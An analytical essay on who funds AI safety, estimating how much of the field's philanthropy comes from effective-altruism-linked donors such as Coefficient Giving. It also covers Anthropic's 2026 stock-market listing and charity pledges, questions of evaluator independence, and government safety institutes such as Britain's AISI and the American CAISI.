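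Astralis has at least one tie to EA. Lowe Lundin, who used to run its AI grantmaking, now heads the LTFF's successor, according to *EA Funds is launching the Transformative AI Fund*. One former employee is a weak reason to call a foundation EA-linked, but counting Astralis would raise the broad share for 2026 from 79% to 85% and leave the middle share unchanged.

### How far the other figures can be trusted

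The Coefficient figure matters most because it is so large. For 2025, Manifund added up the grants listed by two Coefficient funds, $324 million from its AI fund and $85 million from a broader fund for global catastrophic risks. Some of the $85 million may have gone to risks other than AI, but replacing the $409 million total with the $351 million that Coefficient reported for its AI work lowers the middle share only to 87%.

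Manifund describes the $1 billion for 2026 as Coefficient's budget for all catastrophic risks. This appears to be an underestimate, because Coefficient said in September that it was on track to commit over $1 billion to AI safety, security and field-building alone, in addition to its biosecurity funding. A recruitment post on the EA Forum, *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, gave a similar figure for AI grants from Good Ventures and said dozens of other donors would add to it.

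These are commitments, and some will take years to spend. Coefficient's grantmakers recently recommended more than $70 million over two years for Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that might work against their users, and $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress. The table therefore overstates how much Coefficient's grantees will spend in 2026. Because the grants cover several years, some grantees could also keep going for two years or more after Coefficient stopped giving, although they would eventually need another donor.

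The forecasts can change a lot between editions. In the summer edition of its bulletin, Manifund expected Longview to direct $350 million in 2026, but by November it had cut this to $200 million. Manifund got the first figure by doubling the amount that Longview's website had added to its running total by June. The second was a target from a hiring page that Longview has since taken down. The summer table gave a middle share of 81% and a broad share of 85%. The middle share fell ten points between the two editions, and more than half of that drop comes from the new Longview figure and the addition of Astralis and GTR, a fund that the German investor Jan Beckers launched in September.

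AISTOF doesn't publish annual totals, so the $15 million figure for its 2025 giving is a guess. The $40 million figure for 2026 comes from private conversations, while Trace, Manifund's own grants database, lists $25 million. Manifund says Trace relies on best guesses for funders that don't report their donations. The EA-linked share is nearly the same with either 2026 figure.

Some money is counted twice, but not enough to matter. AISTOF made $1.75 million of its 2025 grants through Manifund, and the LTFF put about $2 million into the first Lightcone Commons round. Even if Coefficient had supplied all the money BlueDot gave away in 2026, the known overlaps for that year would come to about $16 million, less than 1% of the total.

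A bigger problem is that a single row can combine money from different kinds of donor. Tallinn was SFF's main funder for years, but in its main 2026 round he gave $34.1 million and Moskovitz gave $29 million. Moskovitz also pledged about $5 million to the first Lightcone Commons round. If the table sorted this money by donor instead of by organisation, the middle share for 2026 would rise from 71% to about 73%.

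### What the table leaves out

The table would have to be missing about $434 million from donors with no EA link for the middle share in 2025 to fall to half, and about $778 million for the same to happen in 2026.

The known gifts from outside foundations are far smaller than that. The Future of Life Institute granted about $7 million in 2025. The Packard Foundation's *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute* lists gifts of $300,000 that year and $150,000 in 2026 from the David and Lucile Packard Foundation, one of the larger American foundations, for a series of meetings between leading scientists. Packard also contributed to a joint fund of just over $10 million that four AI companies started in late 2023. The Frontier Model Forum's *Announcement of New AI Safety Fund Grantees* names Schmidt Sciences and Tallinn among the other backers. The chipmaker Nvidia made a larger commitment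 in October 2026, promising computing power worth $250 million over five years for British research on the safety and security of AI agents. Adding one year's worth, $50 million, to the 2026 total would lower the middle estimate of the EA-linked share to 69%.

Including other missing grants would raise the share. Coefficient doesn't publish all its grants promptly, and its public database still lacks its largest ever AI safety grant, $160 million for a new alignment organisation called Resolution. If it had made another $100 million of unlisted grants in 2025, the middle share for that year would be 90%. The table also omits Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs on giving. EA Forum writers have included it in their totals of EA funding. Its grants include $500,000 to the research group FAR.AI to test whether AI models manipulate people.

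There may also be many private donors whom nobody has counted. Manifund's database already covered more than 700 funders when it launched in August 2026 with the post *Announcing Trace*. Most of them are presumably small, but the thirteen funders in the table clearly aren't all of AI safety philanthropy.

One published figure suggests that the missing amount could be very large. Coefficient Giving's *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) puts philanthropic spending on climate change at $9–15 billion in 2023 and estimates that this was about 20 times philanthropic spending on AI safety and security in 2024. That implies $450–750 million for AI safety and security in 2024. Coefficient itself committed $168 million that year, which would have been 22–37% of the total.

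This is hard to reconcile with the lists of funders. McAleese's total for 2024 is only about $245 million even if we replace his figure for Open Philanthropy with Coefficient's higher one and add $30 million for Longview, which gave less than that in 2024. Coefficient may have used a much wider definition of "safety and security", or may have meant the comparison only as a rough guide. But if Coefficient was right and meant the same field, most of the money in 2024 came from donors that the other estimates miss, and the 88% figure for 2025 is probably much too high.

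Counting company research budgets would change the EA-linked share more than counting small foundations. In 2023 McAleese estimated that the safety teams at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and the start-up Conjecture together cost $32 million a year, with a range of $19–54 million. He based this on guesses about salaries and team sizes, the largest of which was 40 people. Open Philanthropy gave $46 million that year, so the companies may already have been spending almost as much. The companies have grown a great deal since then. Including their spending on safety research, along with government spending, would lower the EA-linked share of the field's funding, but nobody has measured well by how much.

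Counting company spending on AI safety wouldn't make nonprofits any less dependent on EA-linked funders. A researcher at Google DeepMind can keep working if Coefficient closes, but a small nonprofit that loses its Coefficient grant can't pay its staff from DeepMind's budget. The share of philanthropy is therefore the figure that matters for organisations that live on donations.

### One dominant funder

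Most of the EA-linked funding comes from a single organisation, Coefficient, which gave 72% of all the money in the table for 2025. Manifund expects it to give 54% in 2026.

AI safety philanthropy in 2025 was as concentrated as it would be with 1.8 funders of equal size. The equivalent figure for 2026 is 3.0, although grant seekers have thirteen funders to consider. Each figure is one divided by the sum of the funders' squared shares of total funding, a sum economists often use to measure concentration.

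In its 2025 appeal to donors, Coefficient acknowledged that it and Good Ventures made up "a concentrated share" of AI safety philanthropy and said that other donors could correct its blind spots. As an example, it said it had been slow to recognise that advances in AI were making technical safety research more worthwhile, while AISTOF had already been funding such work independently.

Good Ventures also declines to support some projects that Coefficient's staff consider outstanding, including some conservative AI policy groups. Conservative groups may want recognisably conservative donors anyway, and European groups may want European donors, because politicians look at who pays for the advice they receive.

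Many of Coefficient's strongest grantees want no more than half their money to come from Good Ventures. A grantee with $1 million from other donors can then accept up to $1 million from Good Ventures, and each further dollar it raises elsewhere lets it accept another from Good Ventures. Outside money therefore affects the grantee's budget more than its share of the total suggests. But a grantee at that limit would still lose half its budget if Good Ventures withdrew.

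Coefficient wrote the appeal to attract donors, so it had a reason to stress how much it needed them. It said it could usually find them opportunities two to five times as cost-effective as the last dollar Good Ventures spent on AI safety, and it offered to help them choose. It was already advising more than 20 individual donors in the field. Their money makes the funding less concentrated, but if they follow Coefficient's recommendations, decisions about what to fund remain almost as concentrated as before.

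Coefficient's share of the total is falling, but the amount it gives is growing fast. In August 2026, it committed $352 million to AI safety, slightly more than in all of 2025. To move this quickly, it has reduced the number of approvals required, and a typical grant now needs active approval from only one person besides the staff member who investigated it. Coefficient approved $10 million for an institute led by the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman 12 days after the first conversation. About 43 people work on its AI teams, so a small group of grantmakers has great influence over which safety organisations exist and how large they become.

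The other large donors may not be able to make up the difference if Coefficient's money runs short. In *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (2026), Austin Chen, who founded Manifund, asks what would happen to safety funding if the value of the leading AI companies crashed. He notes that Moskovitz and Tallinn probably both have a good deal of their wealth tied up in AI. A crash could therefore force Coefficient, SFF and Lightcone Commons to cut their grants at the same time.

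## Donors whose money comes from AI companies

Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq on 19 November 2026. The company, its seven co-founders and about half its staff have promised stock to charity. At the 23 November share price, the promised stock was worth roughly $260 billion. If 1% of that went to AI safety, it would exceed the total Manifund expects the field's larger donors to give in 2026. Most of the donors haven't said where their money will go. Whom they ask for advice will largely determine whether it makes the field more or less dependent on EA.

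### How shares become grants

AI companies pay their staff partly in shares that vest, which means employees come to own them in instalments over several years. People who own shares in a private company usually can't sell them until the company arranges a sale or lists on a stock exchange. After a listing, a lock-up agreement stops insiders from selling for some months. They can then sell the shares and give away the cash, or give the shares directly to a charity, a private foundation or a donor-advised fund.

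A donor-advised fund is an account at a charity. A donor who puts shares into one gives up ownership of them, takes the tax deduction at once and recommends grants from the account later. The law sets no annual minimum for these grants, so the money can stay there for years. Anthropic works with providers of these accounts, including Daffy (Pollard, 2026, *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*).

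EA networks can affect this process before employees own any shares, by influencing who joins the company. *Effective Altruism's big payday* (Stock 2026) recounts a former employee's memory of his job interview at Anthropic. The interviewer asked whether he would commit two-thirds of his equity to charity, and he couldn't tell whether the job depended on his answer. He said yes, but resigned before he received any shares. This is one man's recollection, but a company that asks such questions will tend to attract people who have already thought about giving on that scale, many of whom learned to do so from EA.

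A donor's adviser probably matters more than the interview. A newly rich engineer with a demanding job has little time to compare charities, and Longview Philanthropy, Coefficient Giving and GiveWell are among the organisations that already offer to do this. A donor who has never heard of EA could follow their advice and fund exactly what an EA grantmaker would have chosen, while a committed effective altruist could ignore it.

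### What Anthropic and its people have promised

Anthropic sold 980 million shares at $83 each and raised $81.3 billion, a record for a stock-market listing. The price closed at $97.17 on the first day and had dropped to $87.64 by 23 November, according to Canelakes (2026) in *'Voluntary, revocable'*. Every pledge is in stock, so the value of the pledges rises and falls with the share price.

| Pledge | Approximate shares | Value at $87.64 | Who chooses the recipients | When the shares can move |
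|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | 847 million | $74 billion | Anthropic | No timetable |
| Employees' pledges | 240 million | $21 billion | Each employee | Mostly by mid-May 2027 |
| Anthropic's match | 560 million | $49 billion | Follows the employee's gift | With the employee's gift |
| Co-founders' 80% | 1,350 million | $118 billion | Each co-founder | Some around May 2027, the rest by November 2027 |

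The fund holds 5% of the company. Anthropic's board may add another 2% each time the company's value rises 50% above a baseline. TechCrunch reported that the baseline is the $83 listing price. If so, the board could make the next addition at about $124.50 a share.

Under the matching scheme, Anthropic gives three shares for every share that a longer-serving employee donates, and one for every share from a newer employee. If an engineer who joined early gives 1,000 shares, charities receive 4,000, worth about $351,000 at the price on 23 November. If a recent hire gives 1,000, charities receive 2,000. The scheme gives the earliest staff the most influence over where the money goes. The founders' histories make it plausible that early staff have closer ties to EA than recent hires do. If so, the match will increase the effect of those ties on where the money goes.

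The employee figures are estimates. According to Faisal (2026) in *Anthropic's Record IPO Could Route $156 Billion to Charity*, Anthropic said it had reserved more than 550 million shares to match pledges made before 30 September, and TechCrunch used that number to estimate that employees have promised $23 billion, valued at $95 a share. *Anthropic's Big Charity Bill for Shareholders*, by Weinberg, reported that the accounts Anthropic showed to prospective investors already included a non-cash expense for its charitable giving.

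The co-founders' pledge is the largest and the least firm. Anthropic's listing documents describe it as a voluntary and revocable statement of intent, and the founders have not decided when to give or to whom. They could use charities, private foundations or donor-advised funds. They could also give away nearly all their wealth and keep control, because the seven of them jointly hold 50.1% of the votes on most shareholder matters through a special share. Each has a say in casting those votes while holding at least 2% of the ordinary shares he or she owned at the listing (Sataua, 2026, *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*). A safety group funded by a co-founder would therefore have a donor who still helped to run an AI company.

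### Where the money may go

Anthropic's fund may give little to AI safety groups outside the company. In *Investing in the public benefit* (2026), Anthropic says it keeps its safety and interpretability research in-house because that work has commercial value as well as public benefit. The fund is for things that don't fit inside the business, and its examples are large donations to traditional nonprofits and direct payments to particular groups of people, such as workers who lose out to AI. Co-founder Jack Clark is "head of public benefit", according to KQED's *Anthropic's Record IPO Raises Hopes for a Charitable Windfall*. Anthropic has not yet published details of how the fund will make decisions.

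Anthropic's other gifts so far don't look like an EA grantmaker's choices. It has promised $50 million to nonprofits in the San Francisco Bay Area, and the first $500,000 went to a food bank, a winter shelter, a church-founded charity for the poor and the firefighters' toy drive. It has set aside $200 million for the effects of AI on jobs and $150 million for a fellowship that places early-career workers in nonprofits to help those organizations use AI. The company gave $40 million this year to Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Canelakes counts that gift as policy spending, separate from charity. Anthropic has said it won't use the fund's shares for lobbying or political gifts.

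Employees' money is more likely to follow EA advice. Faisal lists GiveWell and Longview among the likely recipients, along with AI safety research and global health. *With Anthropic's IPO, Effective Altruism Is Ascendant. Which Is Bad* (Shultz, 2026) cites reports that some employees plan to give to EA-oriented organisations. It also cites the journalist Jasmine Sun, who spoke to dozens of Anthropic employees and found that they talked about the IPO mostly in terms of where to donate. Neither Faisal nor Shultz gives figures, and the employees who discuss charity with reporters may be the keenest on EA.

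Money can also benefit EA without affecting AI safety, as when an engineer gives a million dollars to GiveWell for malaria nets. Much of the excitement around the listing concerns such causes. Singer told Pollard that it was a once-in-a-lifetime chance to reduce extreme poverty. The head of Wild Animal Initiative, which funds research on the welfare of wild animals, expects new support and has met a couple of Anthropic employees. GiveDirectly, which sends cash to poor households, has invested in a supply of mobile phones so it can pay many more people.

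A small part of the employees' pledges would be enough to change who funds AI safety. Suppose they gave the field $1 billion a year, about 1.4% of the $70 billion that their pledges and the match were worth on 23 November. The effect on the share of funding that is EA-linked in the middle sense would depend on who advises the donors. If we add the $1 billion to Manifund's table for 2026, that share rises from 71% to 81% if every donor gives through an EA-linked body, and falls to 46% if none do.

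In the near term, new donors who want expert help will get it mostly from the same advisers as earlier donors. Kumar Garg, whose nonprofit matches donors with scientific projects, told Pollard that "deploying philanthropic capital is hard". Few people know how to assess an AI safety grant, and many of those who do work for funders with EA ties. Coefficient's chief executive, Berger, said in July that Coefficient might grow a lot, but that he didn't expect it to become "overwhelmingly dominant".

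### How close Anthropic is to EA

Dario Amodei's involvement with EA goes back to 2008, before it had a name, according to a New York Times investigation that Shultz summarises. Amodei got to know GiveWell and became a friend of Karnofsky. In a 2010 post on GiveWell's blog, he explained how he had decided between giving $10,000 to a group that worked on tuberculosis in adults and giving it to one that vaccinated African children. He leaned towards the tuberculosis group at first because he thought an adult's death was perhaps two or three times worse than an infant's, but he later changed his mind. Few donors of $10,000 publish such comparisons, which are typical of EA.

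Other founders were also interested in effective altruism. Jared Kaplan has recalled that he and Amodei, when both were doctoral students, spent a car journey discussing how to investigate which charities do the most good. Several of the future founders reportedly took a strong interest in EA while living together in a house in San Francisco. When Daniela Amodei married Karnofsky in 2017, their wedding website described them both as "excited about effective altruism".

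Dario and Daniela Amodei now deny belonging to the effective altruism movement, though Dario said in a 2023 podcast that he was "very sympathetic to a lot of it". Daniela has called effective altruism "a bit of an outdated term".

Émile Torres, a critic who co-developed the TESCREAL theory, calls Anthropic "basically an EA organization" in *Anthropic's IPO and Why You Don't Hate Effective Altruism Enough*, and Torres (2026) expects its IPO to send billions of dollars to EA. That description fits the founders' social world around 2017. In the narrow sense, Anthropic isn't EA-linked, because it doesn't use the name and no EA body runs it. It is EA-linked in the middle sense, because at least two founders openly endorsed EA, but that doesn't show that the company still needs the movement.

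Anthropic's early finances relied on EA-linked donors. Jaan Tallinn led its first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and Moskovitz took part. Bankman-Fried's FTX invested about $500 million the following year. After FTX went bankrupt, its administrators sold the stake to repay customers and other creditors, so none of the later gain went to charity. Anthropic's 2026 listing alone raised more than 650 times as much as the 2021 round. If every EA-linked investor sold their shares, the price might dip, but the loss of their capital would hardly affect the company.

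Control of Anthropic has moved in the same direction. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust can generally appoint a majority of the board, according to the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). The first trustees, in 2023, included Zachary Robinson, who now heads the Centre for Effective Altruism, and the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. More recent appointees have different backgrounds. In January, Anthropic (2026) announced the appointment of Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of California's Supreme Court who was then running the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Ben Bernanke, the former head of the US central bank, has also joined, and Anthropic stressed his experience of how economies react to disruption when he did.

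In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, Mowshowitz (2026), a blogger who writes mostly about AI, judges that Anthropic's trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety. He also notes that the founders and employees can together overrule it. EA's remaining influence on the company therefore comes mainly from the founders' convictions and the people around them, which are much harder to measure than board seats.

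### The Moskovitz stake

Moskovitz was once a nonvoting observer at Anthropic's board meetings. He and Tuna moved their shares into a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they wouldn't profit personally, according to a New York Times article that Matrice Jacobine (2026) excerpted on LessWrong in *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy*. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit, and the article says only that the stake would be worth billions.

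The commentator Bass (2026) says it is Good Ventures. In a post on X on 14 September, he wrote that the foundation's shares made up most of its portfolio and had gone from being worth $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about sixteen months later. Neither the spokesman nor the Times confirmed this figure, and Bass is a hostile critic who was calling for a congressional investigation, but the amount is plausible for an early investor. If he valued the shares at the last private price before the listing, about $59, the same holding would have been worth around $11.5 billion on 23 November.

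If he is right about who holds the stake, it matters a great deal to AI safety. Coefficient expects to commit over $1 billion to the field in 2026, mostly from Good Ventures, and the $7.7 billion stake would cover more than seven years at that rate. The field's largest EA-linked donor would then depend on one AI company's success for much of its capacity to give. That dependence would end once Good Ventures sold the shares. The money would still have come from Anthropic, but a later crash in AI stocks would no longer affect it.

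### Do evaluators depend on the share price?

Bass uses the stake to attack METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities and that Dario Amodei has suggested as an outside evaluator. He argues that METR gets its money from a network of safety groups whose main funder, Good Ventures, owns Anthropic shares. If Anthropic failed, he says, METR's funders would fail too, so METR can't harm the company without endangering its own funding. He concludes that METR is "on Anthropic's payroll".

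By his own account, the money comes from a foundation that Anthropic doesn't run, so "payroll" is the wrong word. The financial pressure on any one evaluator is also smaller than he implies. Larkfield, the invented testing institute, gets $4 million of its $10 million budget from Coefficient. If Anthropic shares made up 60% of Good Ventures' portfolio, a damning Larkfield report that lowered Anthropic's share price by 2% would reduce the portfolio's value by 1.2%. If the foundation then cut every grant in proportion to its losses, Larkfield would lose about $48,000. A reputation for soft testing would probably cost it more.

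A crash of the kind Chen asked about is a more serious danger. If Anthropic's shares lost half their value, Larkfield would lose $1.2 million by the same calculation, and many of its peers would face similar cuts at the same time. This risk is a good reason for evaluators to want other funders, but it gives each evaluator very little reason to slant a particular result.

Larkfield's staff might worry more about annoying Moskovitz, who decides on the grants. But on the day of the listing he told the Times that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing", and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down. An evaluator trying to please him would have little reason to hide bad news about Anthropic. His public statements are only weak evidence of what he wants, though. The transfer to a nonprofit doesn't completely answer Bass either, because it removed the couple's personal profit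 but any grants the nonprofit makes still grow with the share price.

Bass's theory is also hard to test. He thinks METR must protect Anthropic, and that alarm about AI helps Anthropic by creating hype and, eventually, favourable regulation, so either a lenient or a frightening report would fit his theory. To show that funding biases an evaluator, a critic would need to compare its findings on Anthropic's models with its findings on similar models from companies its funders don't own, or with the findings of evaluators who have different donors.

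### Is EA too tied to the industry to oppose it?

Williams (2026) makes a broader charge in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, published on the day of the listing. He argues that effective altruists are entangled with the companies and too willing to let AI take over from humanity, so humanists should lead instead. The second complaint is about values, and records of share ownership can't settle it, because people could favor or oppose AI taking over whether or not they own stock in an AI company.

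The facts about Anthropic support his first complaint. EA-linked donors invested in the company early, its staff may become some of EA's biggest donors, and one of Open Philanthropy's founders works there and is married to its president. Personal ties like these may matter more than the shares, because friendships, marriages and hopes of a job would remain after a foundation sold its stock, and they can make it hard for even honest people to campaign against the company.

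The best reply is that the same money also funds the industry's critics. Moskovitz is the largest funder of AI safety nonprofits, and some people who work on AI risk want development to slow or stop. When Anthropic's shares rise, Moskovitz may have more to give them. Bass agrees that this happens and regards it as the scandal. In his account, the company's growth finances an ever louder campaign of fear about AI. He and Williams can both be right only if the campaign is loud but doesn't threaten the companies.

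People who defend working with AI companies also say that investors and insiders can push the companies towards caution. Moskovitz's experience suggests otherwise. He donated to OpenAI, fell out with its leaders as it became more of a business, helped to start Anthropic as a safer alternative, and now thinks Anthropic is racing too. Mowshowitz reads the company's filing as a plan to have AI improve itself, justified by the claim that Anthropic would otherwise lose to its rivals. He also reads it as a refusal to slow down unless the whole industry does. An early EA-linked investment gave access to the company but evidently not much control over its pace.

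It would help to know which groups the EA-linked donors fund. A funder that has billions in Anthropic stock and gives large sums to campaigns for a binding pause or a ban on superintelligence is acting against its financial interest. If it funds technical research generously but declines to support campaigns that could halve the share price, that supports Williams's argument, although the funder might also think those campaigns are a bad idea. Grant totals alone don't show which explanation is right.

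### The OpenAI Foundation and two kinds of independence

A donor can be independent of EA and still have close ties to an AI company. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, owns a large stake in OpenAI. In October 2025 it committed $25 billion, with no deadline, to health and AI resilience. The resilience grants it was finalising in June amount to about 0.5% of that commitment. Faisal reports that Anthropic considers its new fund roughly comparable to the foundation.

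Outsiders can't count how many recipients also depend on Coefficient's money, since no list of those grants has been published. The overlap could be large, because a new funder looking for experienced safety groups will mostly find ones that EA-linked funders built up. A grant from OpenAI's foundation would make such a group less dependent on EA but more dependent on an AI company.

| Source of money | Ties to EA | Ties to an AI company |
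|---|---|---|
| Coefficient Giving | Strong | Its main donors' Anthropic stake |
| Anthropic Public Benefit Fund | The founders' history | Anthropic owns it |
| Anthropic employees | Vary with the donor and the adviser | Their jobs, and their shares until they sell |
| OpenAI Foundation | None known | Owns a large stake in OpenAI |
| Astralis Foundation | One former employee | Refuses money from the major AI companies and their staff |

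Few large donors are free of both AI company money and links to EA. If we remove the OpenAI Foundation and every funder that is EA-linked in the middle or broad sense from Manifund's table for 2026, $130 million remains, or 7% of the total. It comes from Astralis, Schmidt Sciences and the GTR AI Safety Fund. Eric Schmidt, who co-founded Schmidt Sciences, made his fortune running Google, one of the three leading AI developers. Without his money, $110 million remains, and most of that is what Astralis hoped in August to raise by the end of the year.

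## Government money and government institutes

Government money comes from neither EA donors nor AI-company shares, but there isn't much of it. In 2025, six government bodies and programmes working on AI safety together had about $138 million, equal to roughly a quarter of the $566 million that Manifund counted from the field's larger philanthropic funders. In 2026 they had slightly less, while philanthropic funding was on course to more than triple.

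### What governments spend

Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests advanced models and studies how to make them safer, has by far the largest budget. DSIT, the science department that runs it, allotted it £66 million for 2025/26 and £60 million for each of the next four years (DSIT, 2025). DSIT described the £60 million as enough to maintain current operations. The government has since promised the institute another £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If ministers spread this over the three financial years from April 2027, AISI will have £100 million a year.

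Britain also has the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), which pays for risky long-term science. ARIA's budget is due to grow from £184 million in 2025/26 to £400 million in 2029/30, but only a small part goes to AI safety. Its Safeguarded AI programme, which looks for mathematical guarantees that an AI system will stay within set limits, began in 2024 with £59 million.

The American equivalent of AISI is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). For the 2026 financial year, Congress told NIST to spend at least $55 million on AI research and measurement, of which up to $10 million could go to the centre, according to Federal Budget IQ. *NIST Budget Update* (Gates and Szakal, 2026) puts the centre's budget at $11 million and NIST's request for 2027 at $28 million. The House of Representatives' draft budget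 for 2027 would cut funding for NIST's laboratory programmes from $844 million to $725 million, so the centre would be competing for less money.

The EU AI Office both enforces the European Union's AI law and promotes European AI, so its safety spending is hard to separate from its other spending. In 2025 it offered €9.08 million in contracts to outside experts to help assess dangers such as loss of control and biological misuse. Canada's 2024 federal budget gave C$50 million over five years to a new AI safety institute. Singapore opened a Digital Trust Centre with S$50 million in 2022 and made it the country's AI safety institute two years later.

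| Body or programme | What the money covers | 2025 ($ million) | 2026 ($ million) |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI (UK) | Testing, research and grants | 88 | 80 |
| ARIA's Safeguarded AI (UK) | Research grants | 20 | 20 |
| CAISI (US) | Testing and standards | 11 | 11 |
| EU AI Office | Outside safety experts only | 4 | 4 |
| Canada's institute | Research and testing | 7 | 7 |
| Singapore's institute | Research and testing | 8 | 8 |
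| **Total** | | **138** | **130** |

The conversions use $1.34 to the pound and approximate 2025 rates for the other currencies. Each financial year is matched with the calendar year it mostly overlaps, except that the American figure for 2026 is used for both years. The yearly amounts assume even spending over four years for ARIA, three for the EU, and five each for Canada and Singapore. Those four rows rely on amounts announced at the start, so the true figures may have changed. None of them is large enough to change the comparison much.

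Adding this money to Manifund's totals lowers the EA-linked share (in the middle sense) from 88% to 71% for 2025 and from 71% to 66% for 2026. Government spending equaled 24% of philanthropic giving in 2025 and 7% in 2026. It would have equaled about 11% in 2026 even if Britain's extra money and the American increase had both arrived that year.

Most of the money also stays inside government, where it pays civil servants to test models. Outside groups benefit when an institute makes grants. AISI's £5 million Challenge Fund, for example, offered researchers up to £200,000 per project, according to Government Technology's *New Challenge Fund launched for AI security research*. Nonprofits that lost their Coefficient Giving grants could apply to such a fund, but it is far too small to replace that funding for many of them.

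### Wider counts

Governments look much more important if the count includes all their spending on AI. AISI's £240 million is part of £2 billion that Britain set aside for its AI Opportunities Action Plan. According to Civil Service World's *Spending Review*, the plan also includes a twentyfold expansion of the computing power available to researchers, and up to £500 million for a unit that supports British AI companies. Separately, the UK government announced that UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the main public funder of British science, has committed £1.6 billion to AI over four years.

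| What counts as government spending on AI safety in 2026 | Total ($ million) | Compared with philanthropy |
|---|---|---|
| The six bodies and programmes above | 130 | 7% |
| Plus NIST's other AI work and the EU AI Office's own staff | 195 | 11% |
| Plus the rest of Britain's AI action plan, mostly computing power and support for companies | 785 | 42% |
| Plus UKRI's spending on AI | 1,320 | 71% |

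The second row assumes that the EU AI Office employs 125 people at €150,000 each. AISI's budget should already include staff costs. The third row assumes that the action plan's £2 billion covers the same four years as AISI's funding. The last row may count some spending twice, because UKRI runs some programmes for DSIT.

The first row, or at most the second, gives the fairer comparison. The lower rows are little help in judging how much the field depends on EA. A supercomputer that a British biologist uses to study proteins doesn't replace a grant to a group that tests whether models deceive their users, and public investment in AI start-ups may speed up the technology that the safety field worries about.

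### What a donor can't buy

A large donor could easily afford an institute the size of AISI. In 2025, Coefficient committed $351 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building, more than the roughly $322 million Britain had planned to give AISI over four years. But a government institute has some things that donors would struggle to buy.

One advantage of a government institute is access to models. DSIT (2026) reports that AISI has agreements with the major developers, has tested more than 30 of the most advanced models, and has over 100 technical staff. Because the agreements are voluntary, AISI's advantage over a nonprofit such as METR is one of degree. A company has more reason to cooperate with a government that may later regulate it than with a charity. Officials can also combine test results with secret intelligence about weapons and hostile states.

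Legal power is a clearer advantage, and the EU AI Office has the most of any of these bodies. Founders Pledge noted that it was due to become the first regulator with binding enforcement authority over frontier AI on 2 August 2026. Under EU law, it can demand information from developers and fine them up to 3% of their worldwide turnover, which no donor can do.

Governments can also plan further ahead. AISI's budget runs for four years, while Coefficient's recent large grants to Redwood Research and Epoch AI run for two and three years, respectively. But a signed grant may be more secure, because DSIT calls its figures a guide and keeps the right to move money away from programmes that underspend or underperform.

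### Elections and new names

After the change of president in 2025, the American centre was expected to lose staff. That February, the head of one policy group told Fortune (2025) that the layoffs would severely damage the government's ability to study AI safety. The centre survived, but the Trump administration dropped "safety" from its name and shifted its focus to "innovation", according to SAN's *Third AI leader out in a year*. By March 2026, NIST (2026) listed the centre's focus areas as spreading AI through the American economy, promoting American AI abroad, tracking competition with China, supporting secure deployment and protecting American AI from adversaries.

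The work changed less than the new language suggests. NIST's plans for a larger 2027 budget still included testing commercial models for cyber, chemical and biological threats. Dickey's *AI by any other name?* explains that on 29 September 2026, Trump ordered federal agencies to replace "artificial intelligence" with "superintelligence". The centre is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence.

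The loss of openness is more serious than the new names. ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report, found that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said the centre's staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear officials could soften or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. Both could be right, but a safety tester that doesn't publish is of limited use to anyone outside government.

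Some members of Congress want to protect the centre. In June a House committee advanced a bill that would establish it in law and authorise its funding, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish, but Congress would still have to approve the money each year, and a president could still choose a director who preferred to keep results private.

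AISI has had an easier time. A Conservative government founded it in 2023, and Labour kept it after winning the 2024 election. In 2025 it changed "Safety" in its name to "Security" but kept its technical programme. Andy Burnham's government then promised it more money. The British and American institutes started within months of each other with similar aims, so politics explains much of today's funding gap of about eight to one.

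An election can therefore endanger a government institute, just as losing a major donor can endanger a charity. These risks are mostly unrelated, so a field with both kinds of funding is safer than one that depends entirely on either.

### Who works in the institutes

If every EA-linked donor stopped giving tomorrow, AISI and its American counterpart would keep almost all their money. Their staff are a harder case.

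The people who first ran the two institutes mostly came from politics, business and the civil service. Rishi Sunak's government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to chair the taskforce that became AISI. AISI's first director, Oliver Ilott, was a career civil servant. Elizabeth Kelly, the first director of the US institute, had been an economic adviser in the Biden White House. AISI's present directors are Henry de Zoete, who previously advised Sunak on AI, and Nate Burnikell.

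EA-linked backgrounds were more common among technical leaders and advisers. Before becoming AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung worked at OpenAI and, earlier, co-founded the Centre for the Governance of AI. The centre began inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute and received Open Philanthropy money. AISI's research director, Geoffrey Irving, came from Google DeepMind. The British taskforce's early advisory board included the alignment researcher Paul Christiano, but also the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio and the head of Britain's signals intelligence agency.

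A shortage of experts explains this pattern. In 2023 few people knew how to test a language model for catastrophic abilities, and many of those who did worked for AI companies or for nonprofits that EA donors had funded. A government that wanted experts within months had to recruit from both. These appointments are too few to show how many of AISI's 100-odd technical staff have similar backgrounds, and the proportion could be quite different now.

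Christiano's next job caused the best-known dispute. In March 2024 VentureBeat reported that some NIST employees were threatening to resign over his expected appointment as head of AI safety at the American institute, because they feared that his ties to EA would compromise its objectivity. The employees were anonymous, so it is hard to judge how many shared this view. Christiano's defenders pointed to his technical record, which included helping to develop training from human feedback, the method that made ChatGPT possible. The Commerce Department appointed him the following month. He left the Anthropic trust on which he had been serving, which removed the formal conflict of interest but couldn't change his friendships or how he thought.

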